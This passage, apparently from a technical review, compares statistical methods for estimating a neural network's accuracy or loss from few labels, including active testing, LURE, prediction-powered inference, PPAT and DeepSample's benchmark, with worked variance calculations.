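A 0-or-1 error equals its own square, so sᵢ = μᵢ and V = R − R², the value for random sampling. For cross-entropy, V depends on how well the surrogate predicts the label. If it gives the true class nearly all the probability, it predicts the loss almost exactly, so sᵢ is close to μᵢ² and V is close to zero.

A surrogate that has no more information than the network can do worse than random sampling, even if it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose there are two classes, and the network is 99% confident on nine inputs out of ten and 60% confident on the rest. The expected loss is 0.056 on a confident input and 0.673 on an unsure one, so sampling by expected loss is twelve times as likely to pick a given unsure input as a given confident one. But the largest losses, of 4.6, occur on the few confident inputs that the network gets wrong. The variance per label is therefore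 0.396, against 0.226 for random sampling. Overconfidence may therefore not be the only reason why the ResNet-18's own entropy did worse than random sampling on Fashion-MNIST.

The gain for accuracy on CIFAR-10 needs another explanation, and two details of the experiment could account for most of the gain. One is the floor, which Kossen and colleagues added as a safety measure. Like the square root, it moves draws from risky inputs to safe ones. With the error rates of Gogulapati's five confidence bins, sampling in proportion to p has a relative efficiency of 1, and adding the floor raises it to about 1.7.

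The second effect comes from the small pool. An experimenter who chooses 200 of 1,000 images to label by expected error soon uses up most of the risky ones. The remaining images contain few errors, so the estimates from later steps are much more precise. With the same five error rates and no floor, this effect alone gives a relative efficiency of about 1.5 at 200 labels. The floor and the small pool together give about 2.5. The second effect almost disappears in a pool of 10,000.

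The ensemble may also have contributed, because averaging several networks usually makes the predicted probabilities less extreme, and selection probabilities that are too even do less harm than ones that are too uneven. None of this gives a tester with a large pool a reason to sample in proportion to the expected error. The surrogate's predictions are just as easy to use with the square-root rule, which reached about 2.5 on the same bins without a small pool or a floor.

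### Random sampling wins in 2026

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues ran LURE again in 2026 as a baseline for their own method, which also uses predictions for the unlabelled inputs. Over 1,000 repetitions, random sampling had a lower median squared error than LURE on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a collection of small photographs in 200 classes). On CIFAR-10, the median squared error after 500 labels was 0.0025 for LURE and 0.0013 for random sampling.

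They say this probably happened because the surrogate tracked the true losses poorly. LURE uses the surrogate's expected losses to set its selection probabilities, which determine its weights. If the expected losses are wrong, inputs with a high true loss can get large weights, which raises the variance.

The experiment differed from the one in 2021 in several ways:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
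| Tested model | ResNet-18 or WideResNet | linear classifier on CLIP's image descriptions |
| Surrogate | ensemble of 5 or 10 full networks | one small Bayesian network on the same descriptions |
| Pool | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
| Largest share of the pool labelled | half | 5% |
| Loss | cross-entropy, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 | cross-entropy |

In the 2026 test, the classifier and the surrogate both received only CLIP's numerical description of each image. If CLIP describes a dog much as it describes a cat, both models are likely to be wrong. The surrogate then adds little information, as in the two-class example above. The pool was also too large for the sampling to use up the risky images.

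The selection rule may be partly to blame too. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues recommend the square-root rule, here q ∝ √s, but for LURE they kept q proportional to the expected loss itself because the loss is never negative. Their argument for the square-root rule is about the loss's uncertainty, though, so it still applies when the loss is never negative. In the two-class example, using √s would lower the variance from 1.75 times that of random sampling to 0.98 times. The measured disadvantage on CIFAR-10 was a factor of 1.9, so the choice of rule could account for much of it. Nobody seems to have rerun the experiment with the square-root rule.

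A hospital with thousands of images and a few hundred labels is closer to the 2026 setting in pool size. Whether its surrogate is also closer in quality depends on which models the hospital can obtain. A strong, independently trained surrogate could still be worth the effort, but a small one that shares the tested network's features probably would not be.

### Language models and text

Training an ensemble of large language models for every test would take far too much computation. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this training by using a surrogate language model that is prompted with a few labelled examples along with each new text. The surrogate stays fixed for the whole test. The tested models were versions of Llama 2 (2023) and Gemma 3 (2025), and the tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews and detecting hate speech.

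On four such tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels, LURE's median squared error was typically 25% to 50% lower than that of random sampling, and sometimes up to 80% lower. The median reduction over all tasks, models and budgets was 32%, which corresponds to needing about two-thirds as many labels for the same error. The quantity estimated was again cross-entropy loss, not accuracy.

The surrogate could be much smaller than the tested model. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters worked well as a surrogate for Llama 2 with 70 billion. It also worked well for Llama models on MMLU, a harder multiple-choice exam, which supports the earlier finding that a surrogate from a different family is useful. However, active testing lost most of its advantage in the hardest MMLU setting.

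LURE did poorly on film reviews when the 70-billion-parameter Llama served as the surrogate for a model of the same size. The tested model gave the recorded label a probability below 5% for 136 of the 10,000 sentences in the pool, and two-thirds of these 136 labels turned out to be wrong. For the mislabelled sentences, both models gave the correct label a high probability, so the expected loss was low, but the loss on the recorded label was very high. LURE seldom draws such a sentence and gives it a large weight when it does. Removing the 136 sentences solved the problem. The weaker 7-billion-parameter surrogate had worked well even with them in the pool. Nearly 6% of the labels in the CIFAR-100 test set are wrong, so the same effect may have reduced the gains there.

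Active selection helped less in a broader test on text. *Select, Label, Evaluate* (Purificato, Bucarelli et al., 2026) compared eight selection strategies on 18 datasets, mostly by how well they estimated accuracy. The strategies performed about equally, and none beat random sampling consistently. The paper's own strategy, which scores a text by how much the parts of a small attention layer differ on it, was slightly better when few texts were labelled. The results were averaged over only ten runs, too few to detect small differences.

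Purificato and colleagues left LURE out of the benchmark, objecting that it can give accuracies above 100%. They calculate an estimate of 172% for a perfect classifier with 450 labels from a pool of 500. Their calculation sets q to 1/500 at every draw, but for uniform draws without replacement, q rises from 1/500 at the first draw to 1/51 at the last. With those values every weight is 1, and LURE gives exactly 100%. LURE can exceed 100% when the draws are uneven, as the estimate of 106% in the pool of five shows, but so can estimates made with the weights they used instead.

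Those weights are 1/(Nq), which give a biased estimate when texts are drawn without replacement. If a tester drew 600 texts uniformly from the 872 in one of Purificato and colleagues' test sets, the average estimate would be 62% for a model whose true accuracy is 95%. Purificato and colleagues also describe adding the highest-scoring texts at each step. If that choice is not random, no weights can correct for it.

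They report savings of up to 95%, but this figure comes from a stopping rule and is measured against a budget of 1,000 labels. On a collection of film reviews, their strategy stopped after 50 labels because the weighted and unweighted estimates differed by less than one percentage point. Both estimates use the same 50 labels, so they agree automatically whenever the weights are close to 1. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, an estimate from 50 random labels has a standard error of three percentage points.

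## Adjust the estimate with predictions for the whole pool

Importance sampling, stratified sampling, DeepEST and active testing all use the error signal to decide which inputs to label. A tester can also draw the inputs at random and use the signal afterwards to correct for kinds of input that are over- or under-represented in the sample. Every label then counts equally, so a confident error cannot get the very large weight that importance sampling sometimes gives it.

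### The difference estimator

Before labelling anything, the tester gives each input i a predicted error mᵢ, such as 1 minus the network's confidence or 1 minus a surrogate's probability for the network's class. Let m̄ be the average prediction over the whole pool. After labelling n random inputs, the tester estimates the error rate as

R̂ = m̄ + (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − mᵢ)

with the sum running over the sample. The first term would be the error rate if the predictions were right. The second term uses the labelled inputs to measure how far off the predictions are. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator.

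In a random sample, the average of eᵢ − mᵢ is an unbiased estimate of R − m̄, its average over the pool. Adding m̄ gives an unbiased estimate of R, however bad the predictions are, as long as they are made without using the sampled labels. A surrogate trained on those labels would predict them too well, and the correction would be too small.

Since the tester knows m̄ exactly, only the second term varies from sample to sample. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, gives the variance as

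Var(R̂) = (1 − n/N) × S²/n

where S² is the variance of the residuals eᵢ − mᵢ over the pool. Good predictions leave small residuals and a precise estimate.

Suppose the predicted chances of error in the example pool are correct, at 1% for each easy input and 30% for each hard one. A random sample of 200 inputs contains 20 hard ones on average, but the tester happens to draw 28 and finds 10 errors, so the plain estimate of the error rate is 5.0%. The average prediction is 5.06% in the sample and 3.9% in the pool, so the sample is harder than the pool by 1.16 points. Subtracting this from the plain estimate gives an error rate of 3.84% and an accuracy of 96.2%, close to the true 96.1%.

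With correct predictions, the difference estimator's variance per label is the average of p(1−p), which is 0.0299 for the example pool, compared with 0.0375 for random sampling alone. Proportional allocation also gives 0.0299, because both methods remove the error that comes from how many hard inputs happen to be sampled. Proportional allocation fixes that number in advance, and the difference estimator corrects for it afterwards. This explains why Fogliato and colleagues gained almost nothing by using the difference estimator within strata, where the predictions hardly vary.

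Wrong predictions harm the difference estimator much less than importance sampling. If the tester predicts a 0.1% error rate on the easy inputs when the true rate is 1%, the variance per label rises by less than 0.1%. The same mistake multiplied the variance by 7.5 when the tester sampled in proportion to p. Importance sampling divides by the predicted probability, so a tenfold mistake in a small probability has a large effect, while the difference estimator subtracts the prediction, so only the gap of 0.9 percentage points matters.

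### The best coefficient

The predictions can still do harm if they vary too much. Suppose the tester has only a flag that is 1 for every hard input and 0 for every easy one, and uses it as the predicted error. Since 70% of the hard inputs are not errors, the variance per label is 0.075, twice that of random sampling. The remedy is to apply only part of the correction. With m̄ₛ for the average prediction in the sample and k for the number of errors found, the estimate becomes

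R̂ = k/n − λ(m̄ₛ − m̄)

Setting λ = 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting λ = 0 ignores the predictions. The quantity in brackets is a control variate. It averages zero over repeated samples, so subtracting any fixed multiple of it leaves the estimate unbiased.

If C is the covariance between e and m over the pool, the variance per label is

V = Var(e) − 2λC + λ² Var(m)

This is lowest at λ* = C/Var(m), where it equals

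V = (1 − ρ²) Var(e)

with ρ the correlation between errors and predictions. The relative efficiency is therefore 1/(1−ρ²). Any λ between 0 and 2λ* improves on random sampling.

For the flag, λ* equals the difference between the two error rates, 0.29, and using it brings the variance back to 0.0299. If the predictions are correct probabilities, C equals Var(m) and λ* is 1. In the example pool ρ is 0.45, so even correct probabilities give a relative efficiency of only 1.25. Halving the variance would require a ρ of 0.71.

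A second model that outputs only a class also gives a prediction for each input, which is 1 if it disagrees with the network and 0 if it agrees. With λ = 1, the residual is zero wherever the second model is right, so the variance per label is at most the second model's error rate. For random sampling, the variance per label is roughly the network's error rate. The full correction therefore helps when the second model is clearly more accurate than the network. Suppose the network errs on 7.1% of inputs, and the second model disagrees with it on 80% of those and on 1% of the rest. The relative efficiency is then 2.8 with λ = 1 and 3.0 with the best λ.

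### Prediction-powered inference

In machine learning, this method is known as prediction-powered inference (PPI). *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it for scientists who have a few measurements and many machine predictions. Mozer shows that PPI's estimator for an average is identical to a difference estimator that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976, and argues that the PPI literature has not fully acknowledged this. *Prediction-Powered Inference* does acknowledge it in its discussion of related work. PPI's main contributions are to extend the idea to quantities such as regression coefficients and to accept predictions from any model.

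Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added the coefficient λ and a formula for estimating it from the labels:

λ̂ = Cov(e, m) / [(1 + n/N) Var(m)]

The factor 1 + n/N comes from treating the pool as a second random sample from a larger population. A tester who wants the accuracy on the pool itself can drop the factor, which changes λ̂ by only 2% with 200 labels and 10,000 inputs. Mozer equates this version with the generalised regression estimator, another survey method.

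Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the tuning on simulated data in which each prediction was the outcome plus noise. When the noise varied as much as the outcomes, λ = 1 had no advantage over using the labels alone, because the residual was the noise. The best λ was close to 0.5, which halves the variance. Their tuned intervals were clearly narrower than those from λ = 1 or from the labels alone.

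In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) used PPI to estimate the accuracy of five ResNets on ImageNet, with only each network's own confidence as the prediction. They repeated this over 250 random splits into labelled and unlabelled images. PPI was as precise as using the labelled images alone with about 50% more labels, a relative efficiency of about 1.5. Tuning λ made little difference, which suggests that the confidence values were on roughly the right scale. A tester could get the same gain from any existing random sample without labelling anything new.

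*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists three conditions for the method: the labelled and unlabelled inputs must be comparable, the predicting model must be independent of the labels used for the estimate, and the inputs the model needs must be available throughout. Drawing the labelled sample at random from the pool satisfies the first condition.

Applying a single correction to every group can bias comparisons between them. Suppose a hospital compares a network's accuracy on images from two scanners, and the predicted error rate is five percentage points too low for one scanner and correct for the other. If the hospital calculates one correction from all its labels and applies it to both scanners, the correction cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other, so the comparison remains five points off however many images the hospital labels. Mozer derives this bias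 for experiments with a treated and an untreated group. The hospital can avoid it by calculating a separate correction for each scanner.

### Tuning costs labels

Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that PPI++ always improves on using the labels alone. Their proof holds for large samples, where the estimated λ is close to the best one. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated what happens with few labels, when errors in λ̂ add variance of their own. For data that follow a bell curve, tuning helps only if the correlation is at least

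1/√(n−2)

This is 0.14 for 50 labels and 0.07 for 200. Lavenberg and Welch found an equivalent result for simulation studies in 1981. Errors do not follow a bell curve, but Mani and colleagues show that the same trade-off exists for 0-or-1 data. The trade-off poses little risk to a tester with a few hundred labels and a correlation near 0.5.

The accuracy of a very accurate network is harder to estimate because a small sample often contains no errors. For the MNIST network, which is 99.05% accurate, this happens in 62% of samples of 50. The estimated covariance is then zero, so λ̂ is also zero and the tuned estimate is 100%, the same as without predictions. Fixing λ at 1 avoids this, but the estimate can exceed 100% when the sample happens to be harder than the pool.

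Estimating λ from the same labels as the error rate also introduces a small bias. Mani and colleagues analyse the usual remedy, cross-fitting, in which the tester splits the labels in half, uses each half's λ̂ to correct the other half's estimate, and averages the two. This removes the bias, but each λ̂ is estimated from half as many labels. A tester with labelled data from an earlier, similar test can instead choose λ using that data and keep it fixed. If the predictions are calibrated probabilities, the tester can set λ = 1 without tuning. In preliminary experiments, Fogliato and colleagues found that regression estimators did about as well as the plain difference estimator.

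### Select and adjust together

Random sampling with correct predictions still spends most of its labels on easy inputs. The tester can draw inputs with unequal probabilities qᵢ as well, and weight the residuals instead of the errors:

R̂ = m̄ + (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − mᵢ)/(N qᵢ)

The proof for the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator shows that this is unbiased too. If the predictions are correct, the average squared residual of inputs with error probability p is p(1−p), and the variance per label is

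V = (1/N²) Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)/qᵢ

The same argument that led to the square-root rule now gives q ∝ √(p(1−p)), and

V = (average of √(p(1−p)))²

For the example pool, this variance is 0.0183, the same as for Neyman allocation. The two match for two reasons. First, √(p(1−p)) is the standard deviation of the errors among inputs with error probability p, so each group gets on average the share of labels that Neyman allocation would give it, 132 easy and 68 hard out of 200. Second, the residuals average to zero within each group, so drawing 75 hard inputs instead of 68 does not push the estimate up or down. Without the adjustment, such a difference does shift the importance sampling estimate, and its best variance is 0.0194.

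| Method, correct predictions | Variance per label | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.0375 | 1 |
| Random sampling, adjusted | 0.0299 | 1.25 |
| q ∝ √p | 0.0194 | 1.93 |
| q ∝ √(p(1−p)), adjusted | 0.0183 | 2.05 |

If the tester again wrongly believes that the easy inputs have a 0.1% error rate, the variance in the last row rises to 0.65 times that of random sampling, the same as with Neyman allocation. A tester who can form good strata therefore doesn't need the more complicated formula to estimate accuracy. The adjusted version is more useful when the predictions vary continuously, or when someone has already drawn the sample.

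### Prediction-Powered Active Testing

In July 2026, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combined the adjustment with LURE, the weighted estimator for drawing without replacement. Their method, Prediction-Powered Active Testing (PPAT), uses two extra models. A surrogate gives probabilities for the true label and guides the choice of which inputs to label, as in active testing. A proxy predicts one label for every input in the pool, and the adjustment uses these predictions.

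Let ℓᵢ be the tested network's loss on input i, and gᵢ the loss it would have if the proxy's label were the true one. The average of g over the pool, ḡ, is known. The estimate is

R̂ = (1/n) Σ vₖ [ℓₖ − λ(gₖ − ḡ)]

where vₖ is the LURE weight of the k-th input drawn. With λ = 0 this is LURE, and with uniform draws it is the control-variate estimate given earlier. It is unbiased for any fixed λ, since gᵢ − ḡ averages to zero over the pool.

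The selection rule has to change as well, because the precision now depends on the bracket and no longer on the loss alone. If the losses were known, the best probabilities would be proportional to the size of the bracket. PPAT replaces the unknown loss with the surrogate's predictions:

qᵢ ∝ √E[(ℓᵢ − λ(gᵢ − ḡ))²]

The expectation is over the possible labels under the surrogate. The expression under the root is the variance of the loss under the surrogate plus the squared difference between the expected loss and λ(gᵢ − ḡ). A high expected loss therefore no longer makes an input more likely to be labelled if the proxy already accounts for that loss. Mixing in a small share of uniform sampling keeps every input's selection probability positive.

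The bracket has mean R rather than zero, so chance variation in the weights still adds a little noise. With λ = 1 and the correct error probabilities in place of g, the best variance for the example pool would be 0.0187, slightly above the 0.0183 from the formula that keeps the pool average outside the weighted sum.

The best λ depends on the selection probabilities, which themselves depend on λ, so the tester cannot estimate it from one run. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest two fixed values, 1 and 0.5. If the proxy losses vary about as much as the true ones, the best λ is close to their correlation ρ (strictly, that between the two weighted averages). Then λ = 1 helps when ρ is above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 helps when ρ is above 0.25. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also suggest estimating the λ that makes the brackets vary least over the pool, which is the ordinary regression coefficient of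 ℓ on g. They start at 0.5 and update λ after every 100 labels, which introduces a bias that shrinks as labels accumulate.

They tested PPAT on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet in the cross-entropy experiments where LURE did worse than random sampling, with 500 labels and 1,000 trials. The proxy was a larger CLIP model than the one behind the tested classifiers, and it was not trained on the task. All three choices of λ had a lower median squared error than random sampling and LURE, except that λ = 1 only matched random sampling on Tiny-ImageNet. This is probably because the proxy sometimes predicts the wrong class. If the network gave that class almost no probability, gᵢ is very large although the true loss may be small, and the full correction then adds noise.

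They give exact figures for CIFAR-10:

| Method, 500 labels | Median squared error |
|---|---|
| LURE | 0.0025 |
| Random sampling | 0.0013 |
| PPAT, λ = 1 | 0.00017 |
| PPAT, λ estimated | 0.00012 |
| PPAT, λ = 0.5 | 0.00010 |
| Active inference (Zrnic and Candès) | 0.000098 |

PPAT's error was 8 to 13 times lower than that of random sampling. The last row shows the earlier method from 2024, which also weights residuals but, in the version tested here, chooses all inputs in one batch. It did as well as PPAT, so on this dataset the gain did not require choosing inputs one at a time.

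Much of the gain came from the adjustment. On four datasets, two of them tables of numbers, random sampling with the adjustment beat both plain random sampling and LURE, though PPAT did better still. Smaller CLIP models also worked as proxies on CIFAR-10. With a random forest as the surrogate, PPAT with λ = 1 did no better than LURE, but PPAT with λ = 0.5 still beat it, so 0.5 seems the safer default.

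A tester estimating accuracy is unlikely to get a tenfold gain. Cross-entropy depends heavily on a few confident errors, and a strong proxy can locate many of them, but a 0-or-1 error is harder to predict. A thirteenfold gain from adjustment alone would require a correlation of 0.96 between errors and predictions, whereas Boyeau and colleagues' gain of 50% implies a correlation of about 0.58.

### Fill in every missing label

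Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, went further and dropped the correction. An Active Surrogate Estimator (ASE) averages the surrogate's expected loss over the whole pool. For accuracy, this is

R̂ = (1/N) Σ (1 − πᵢ)

where πᵢ is the surrogate's probability for the class that the network predicted. It is the first term of the difference estimator by itself. The labels serve only to train the surrogate.

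Since the estimate has no importance weights, the tester can choose inputs by any rule, even a deterministic one. Kossen and colleagues devised a rule called XWED, which scores each input by how much several versions of the surrogate, such as the members of an ensemble, disagree about its label. The score counts each possible label in proportion to the loss it would cause, so disagreement that would not affect the estimated loss does not raise it. XWED then picks the input with the highest score.

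In their first image test, they trained an MNIST network on 2,000 digits that included no 7s and estimated its loss on 60,000 digits that did. They retrained the surrogate at intervals during the test. Over 100 runs, ASE had a lower mean squared error than random sampling and LURE. XWED selected many 7s at first and switched to other digits once the surrogate had learned to recognise 7s. When they kept the surrogate fixed, neither ASE nor LURE beat random sampling at any budget.

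The second test used ResNets on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with pools of 2,000 images, up to 50 labels and 1,000 repetitions. There was no shift between training and test images, and the surrogates were ensembles of similar networks. Retraining the surrogates on the new labels made no noticeable difference, so Kossen and colleagues left them fixed. ASE therefore used no test labels, yet its estimates of both cross-entropy and accuracy had far smaller errors than those from random sampling or LURE with 50 labels. ASE's errors were still smaller when the networks had only 10,000 training images.

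### When a biased estimate wins

That result reflects the imprecision of an estimate from 50 labels as much as the quality of the surrogate. For the CIFAR-10 network, which was about 91% accurate, 50 random labels give a standard error of 4 percentage points. A surrogate whose estimate is always 3 points off would still have a lower mean squared error.

An estimate with a fixed bias b has a squared error of b² at every budget, while the error of an unbiased estimate shrinks as V/n. The unbiased estimate becomes better once

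n > V/b²

In the example pool, a surrogate that puts the error rate on easy inputs at 0.1% predicts an overall error rate of 3.09% instead of the true 3.9%, a bias of 0.81 points. The next table lists typical errors (the square root of the MSE) in percentage points, ignoring the finite population correction.

| Labels | Surrogate alone | Random sampling | Random sampling, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
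| 50 | 0.81 | 2.74 | 2.45 |
| 200 | 0.81 | 1.37 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Random sampling becomes more accurate than the surrogate at about 570 labels, and the adjusted estimate does at about 460. If the surrogate's bias were two percentage points, random sampling would need only about 94 labels to overtake it.

The same calculation reconciles the 2022 and 2026 results. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues ran ASE on CIFAR-10 with a fixed surrogate, and at 500 labels its median squared error was 0.0026, twice that of random sampling. Random sampling's error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so ASE would have had the lower error up to about 250 labels, and a much lower error at 50. PPAT with λ = 0.5 would have become more accurate than ASE after about 20 labels. The small 2026 surrogate was probably also a weaker predictor than the 2022 ensembles. ASE's average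 error stayed away from zero throughout the 2026 tests, as expected from a bias that more labels do not remove.

A tester needs random labels to estimate the surrogate's bias b, and the average residual in a random sample provides that estimate. With 50 labels in the example pool, its standard error is 2.4 points, too large to detect a bias of 0.8. Relying on the surrogate alone therefore makes sense only with a few dozen labels and a surrogate trained on data very like the pool. The hospital with a foreign supplier's network is closer to the MNIST test with the missing 7s, where a fixed surrogate had no advantage. With a few hundred labels, the hospital should keep the correction.

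## Compare the methods on the same networks and choose by purpose

Most of the experiments so far compared a new method with random sampling on networks that its inventors picked. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero and colleagues ran eight methods on the same networks with the same budgets. Their results show that the best method depends on what the labels are for, because the methods that find the most errors seldom give the best accuracy estimate.

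### Eight methods on eleven networks

| Method | What it does with the error signal |
|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | ignores it |
| Cross-entropy sampling | ignores it and matches the pool's activations instead |
| Unequal sampling | draws each input with probability proportional to its signal |
| Random groups | splits the pool at random into n groups and draws one input from each in proportion to the signal |
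| Stratified sampling | forms ten strata and gives more labels to those that are large or have widely spread signals |
| Gradient-based sampling | forms the same strata and picks the one where the next label should reduce the variance most |
| Two-stage unequal sampling | picks a stratum in proportion to its total signal, then any input in it at random |
| DeepEST | draws mostly from inputs whose signal is past a threshold |

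Guerriero and colleagues trained three image classifiers for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and held back pools of 60,500, 33,500 and 15,000 images respectively. They also tested two networks that steer a car from camera images, for which they estimated the average squared error of the steering angle. The signals for the classifiers were confidence and the two surprise measures, DSA and LSA. The study used budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels and repeated each setting 30 times, for a total of 33,000 runs.

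### Most methods only matched random sampling

With 200 labels, DeepEST and two-stage unequal sampling gave the worst accuracy estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the other six methods performed similarly. On CIFAR-100, with confidence as the signal, random, stratified and gradient-based sampling were significantly better than the other five. Unequal sampling was unlikely to beat random sampling by much, because drawing inputs in proportion to their error probability gives the same variance as random sampling, even when those probabilities are correct.

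The six methods may not be equally good, even though the study found no significant differences between them. With only 30 runs per method, it could easily have missed one that needed a third fewer labels.

Guerriero and colleagues also counted how often each method was among the three most precise, grouping the runs into 24 combinations of task, budget, dataset and signal. Stratified sampling made the top three in 22 combinations, random sampling in 12, and DeepEST in none. They write that cross-entropy sampling never made the top three either, but their detailed table lists it there in four combinations, all involving the steering networks.

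These counts show how consistently each method did well, but not by how much. The 24 combinations also reuse the same runs, and half of them rank the methods by median error, which ignores rare large misses. DeepEST and two-stage sampling never made the top three. An even split of the top-three places among the other six methods would have given each 12, which is how many random sampling got.

The networks were also less accurate than usual, at 90–95% on MNIST, 65–79% on CIFAR-10 and 57–66% on CIFAR-100. A random sample of 200 MNIST images contained about 15 errors, compared with about two for a network that is 99% accurate. The ranking may therefore not hold for very accurate networks, where a good signal is more useful.

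### Confident errors and rare outliers

On one MNIST network, two-stage sampling guided by confidence had by far the largest root mean squared error, but its median error was similar to the other methods'. Guerriero and colleagues attribute the difference to a few runs that happened to include an input the network misclassified with high confidence, which carries a large weight. Their significance test compares ranks, so it did not show the method to be significantly worse on this network.

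Unequal sampling seemed more stable, but 30 runs may be too few to show its outliers. Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs has an average signal of 0.1, and one stratum contains 4,000 inputs with 98% confidence and 4,000 with 99.98%. Suppose also that the network gets 1% of each group wrong.

- Two-stage sampling treats the whole stratum alike. About 15% of runs with 200 labels include an error from it, and each such error raises the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points.
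- Unequal sampling draws a 99.98% confident error in only about one run in 600, but that error raises the estimate by 250 points.

A study with 30 runs would probably include several outliers from two-stage sampling but none of the huge ones from unequal sampling. It would then rank unequal sampling higher, even though unequal sampling has a far larger true MSE.

The results at different budgets support the same conclusion. An unbiased method should have the lowest error at the largest budget, 800 labels. For the nine classifiers there are 180 combinations of method, signal and network, and in 20 of them the lowest error came at a smaller budget. Chance would explain about five. Fifteen of the 20 involve unequal sampling, random groups or two-stage sampling, the three methods that draw in proportion to the signal. In five of the 20, the error was larger with 800 labels than with 50, and four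 of those five involve unequal or two-stage sampling. Runs with more labels are more likely to include an input that the network confidently misclassifies and that has a huge weight. One such input can add more error than the extra labels remove.

The fifth case is cross-entropy sampling on CIFAR-100, where the 2021 tests had already suggested a bias. The three CIFAR-100 networks would make an average of 78.3 errors in 200 random images. The random samples contained an average of 78.0 errors, but the cross-entropy samples contained 70.4. Because the cross-entropy estimate is based on the plain share of errors in the sample, it overstated accuracy by about four percentage points on average.

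### The same methods on code models

Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison on 17 language models that classify program code, leaving out cross-entropy sampling and adding six methods from survey statistics. The models detect duplicated code, security vulnerabilities and technical debt (code that its programmers have marked as needing repair).

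The next table gives approximate relative efficiencies with 200 labels, based on the typical errors they report. Their random samples appear to have been drawn with replacement, which matters for the small pools of 1,255 and 2,732 inputs, so the last two columns compare each method with random sampling without replacement.

| Method and signal | Duplicates | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
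| DeepEST, confidence | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Unequal sampling, confidence | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Stratified as in *DeepSample*, confidence | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Stratified as in *DeepSample*, DSA | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Evenly spaced strata, confidence | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

DeepEST again estimated accuracy poorly. When guided by confidence, stratified sampling, the most consistent method in 2024, was worse than random sampling on all three tasks. This is probably because it allocates labels according to the spread of the signal within each stratum, which leaves few for inputs with confidence near 100%.

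The method in the last row places its strata at well-separated values of the signal. It found about as many errors as random sampling, which suggests it gave each stratum roughly its proportional share of labels. It was at least as precise as random sampling on all three tasks. These results support using confidence to form the strata but not to decide how many labels each one gets.

On duplicated code, with confidence as the signal, Asgari and colleagues report a typical error of 9.1 points for random groups and 2.6 for unequal sampling, although in theory random groups are slightly more precise when both methods use the same signal. Asgari and colleagues probably ran a different version of random groups from the one Guerriero and colleagues used.

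### When the yardsticks disagree

The ranking also depends on how researchers measure success. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) compares two common measures, the root mean squared error and a significance test of whether a method's average estimate over many runs differs from the true accuracy. It applies them to random sampling and to a Bayesian method that groups the inputs and, for image and text classifiers, starts from a guess based on the network's confidence. The better method differed between the two measures in 22 of 30 settings.

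Root mean squared error and the significance test favour different methods because they measure different things. On ImageNet, the Bayesian method's typical error was about 4.2 points at 20, 60 and 80 labels, which suggests an almost constant bias. Random sampling's error fell from 8.5 to 4.6 points over the same range. The Bayesian method therefore had the lower root mean squared error, while random sampling passed the significance test because it is unbiased. If the Bayesian method's bias stays the same, random sampling becomes more accurate after about 95 labels.

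Zhu and colleagues propose a tolerance test instead. The researcher chooses an acceptable gap ε, repeats the estimate M times and tests whether the average lies less than ε above the truth and less than ε below it. A method passes both tests if

|bias| + t × s/√M < ε

where s is the standard deviation of the estimates over the M runs and t is about 1.66 for 100 runs at the 5% level. A negligible bias no longer disqualifies a method merely because its estimates are consistent, as it can in the ordinary significance test.

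However, a researcher can learn little from the test about how far off one run will be. The term s/√M is the uncertainty of the average, which shrinks with more runs. An unbiased method whose estimates scatter by 10 points would pass with ε = 2 points and 100 runs, since 1.66 × 10/√100 = 1.66, which is less than 2. Zhu and colleagues also give a procedure that sets ε automatically to a margin δ plus t × s/√M. The scatter then cancels, leaving only the condition |bias| < δ. The test is therefore a useful check for bias, but a hospital that estimates accuracy only once also needs to know the scatter.

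The share of runs that come close to the truth isn't enough to compare the methods either. In the example pool, consider the tester who samples in proportion to p but believes the easy inputs have a tenth of their real error rate. With 200 labels, about 91% of that tester's estimates are within 1.5 points of the truth, compared with about 73% for random sampling. But only about 11% are within half a point, compared with about 29% for random sampling. The tester's MSE is also far higher, because of a few enormous misses. A study should therefore report the bias, the scatter and the largest misses, and use enough runs to observe rare large misses.

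### For a release decision

Suppose the hospital will accept a network only if its accuracy is at least 96.5%. The example network should fail, since its accuracy is 96.1%. But the tester with the wrong error probabilities would still estimate its accuracy above this limit in nearly nine runs out of ten, and a tester using random sampling would do so in about half. Neither method's estimate is reliable enough to be the only basis for the decision.

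For this purpose, Guerriero and colleagues recommend stratified sampling. The results on code models suggest a safer version, with five to ten strata based on confidence and labels allocated in proportion to each stratum's size. If no signal predicts the errors, simple random sampling is just as precise and easier to explain to whoever approves the decision.

### To collect errors for retraining

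A team that plans to improve the network may accept a less precise estimate in return for more errors to learn from. With confidence as the signal and 200 labels, the methods in *DeepSample* found these average numbers of errors:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Cross-entropy sampling | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Gradient-based sampling | 28.2 | 68.4 | 86.2 |
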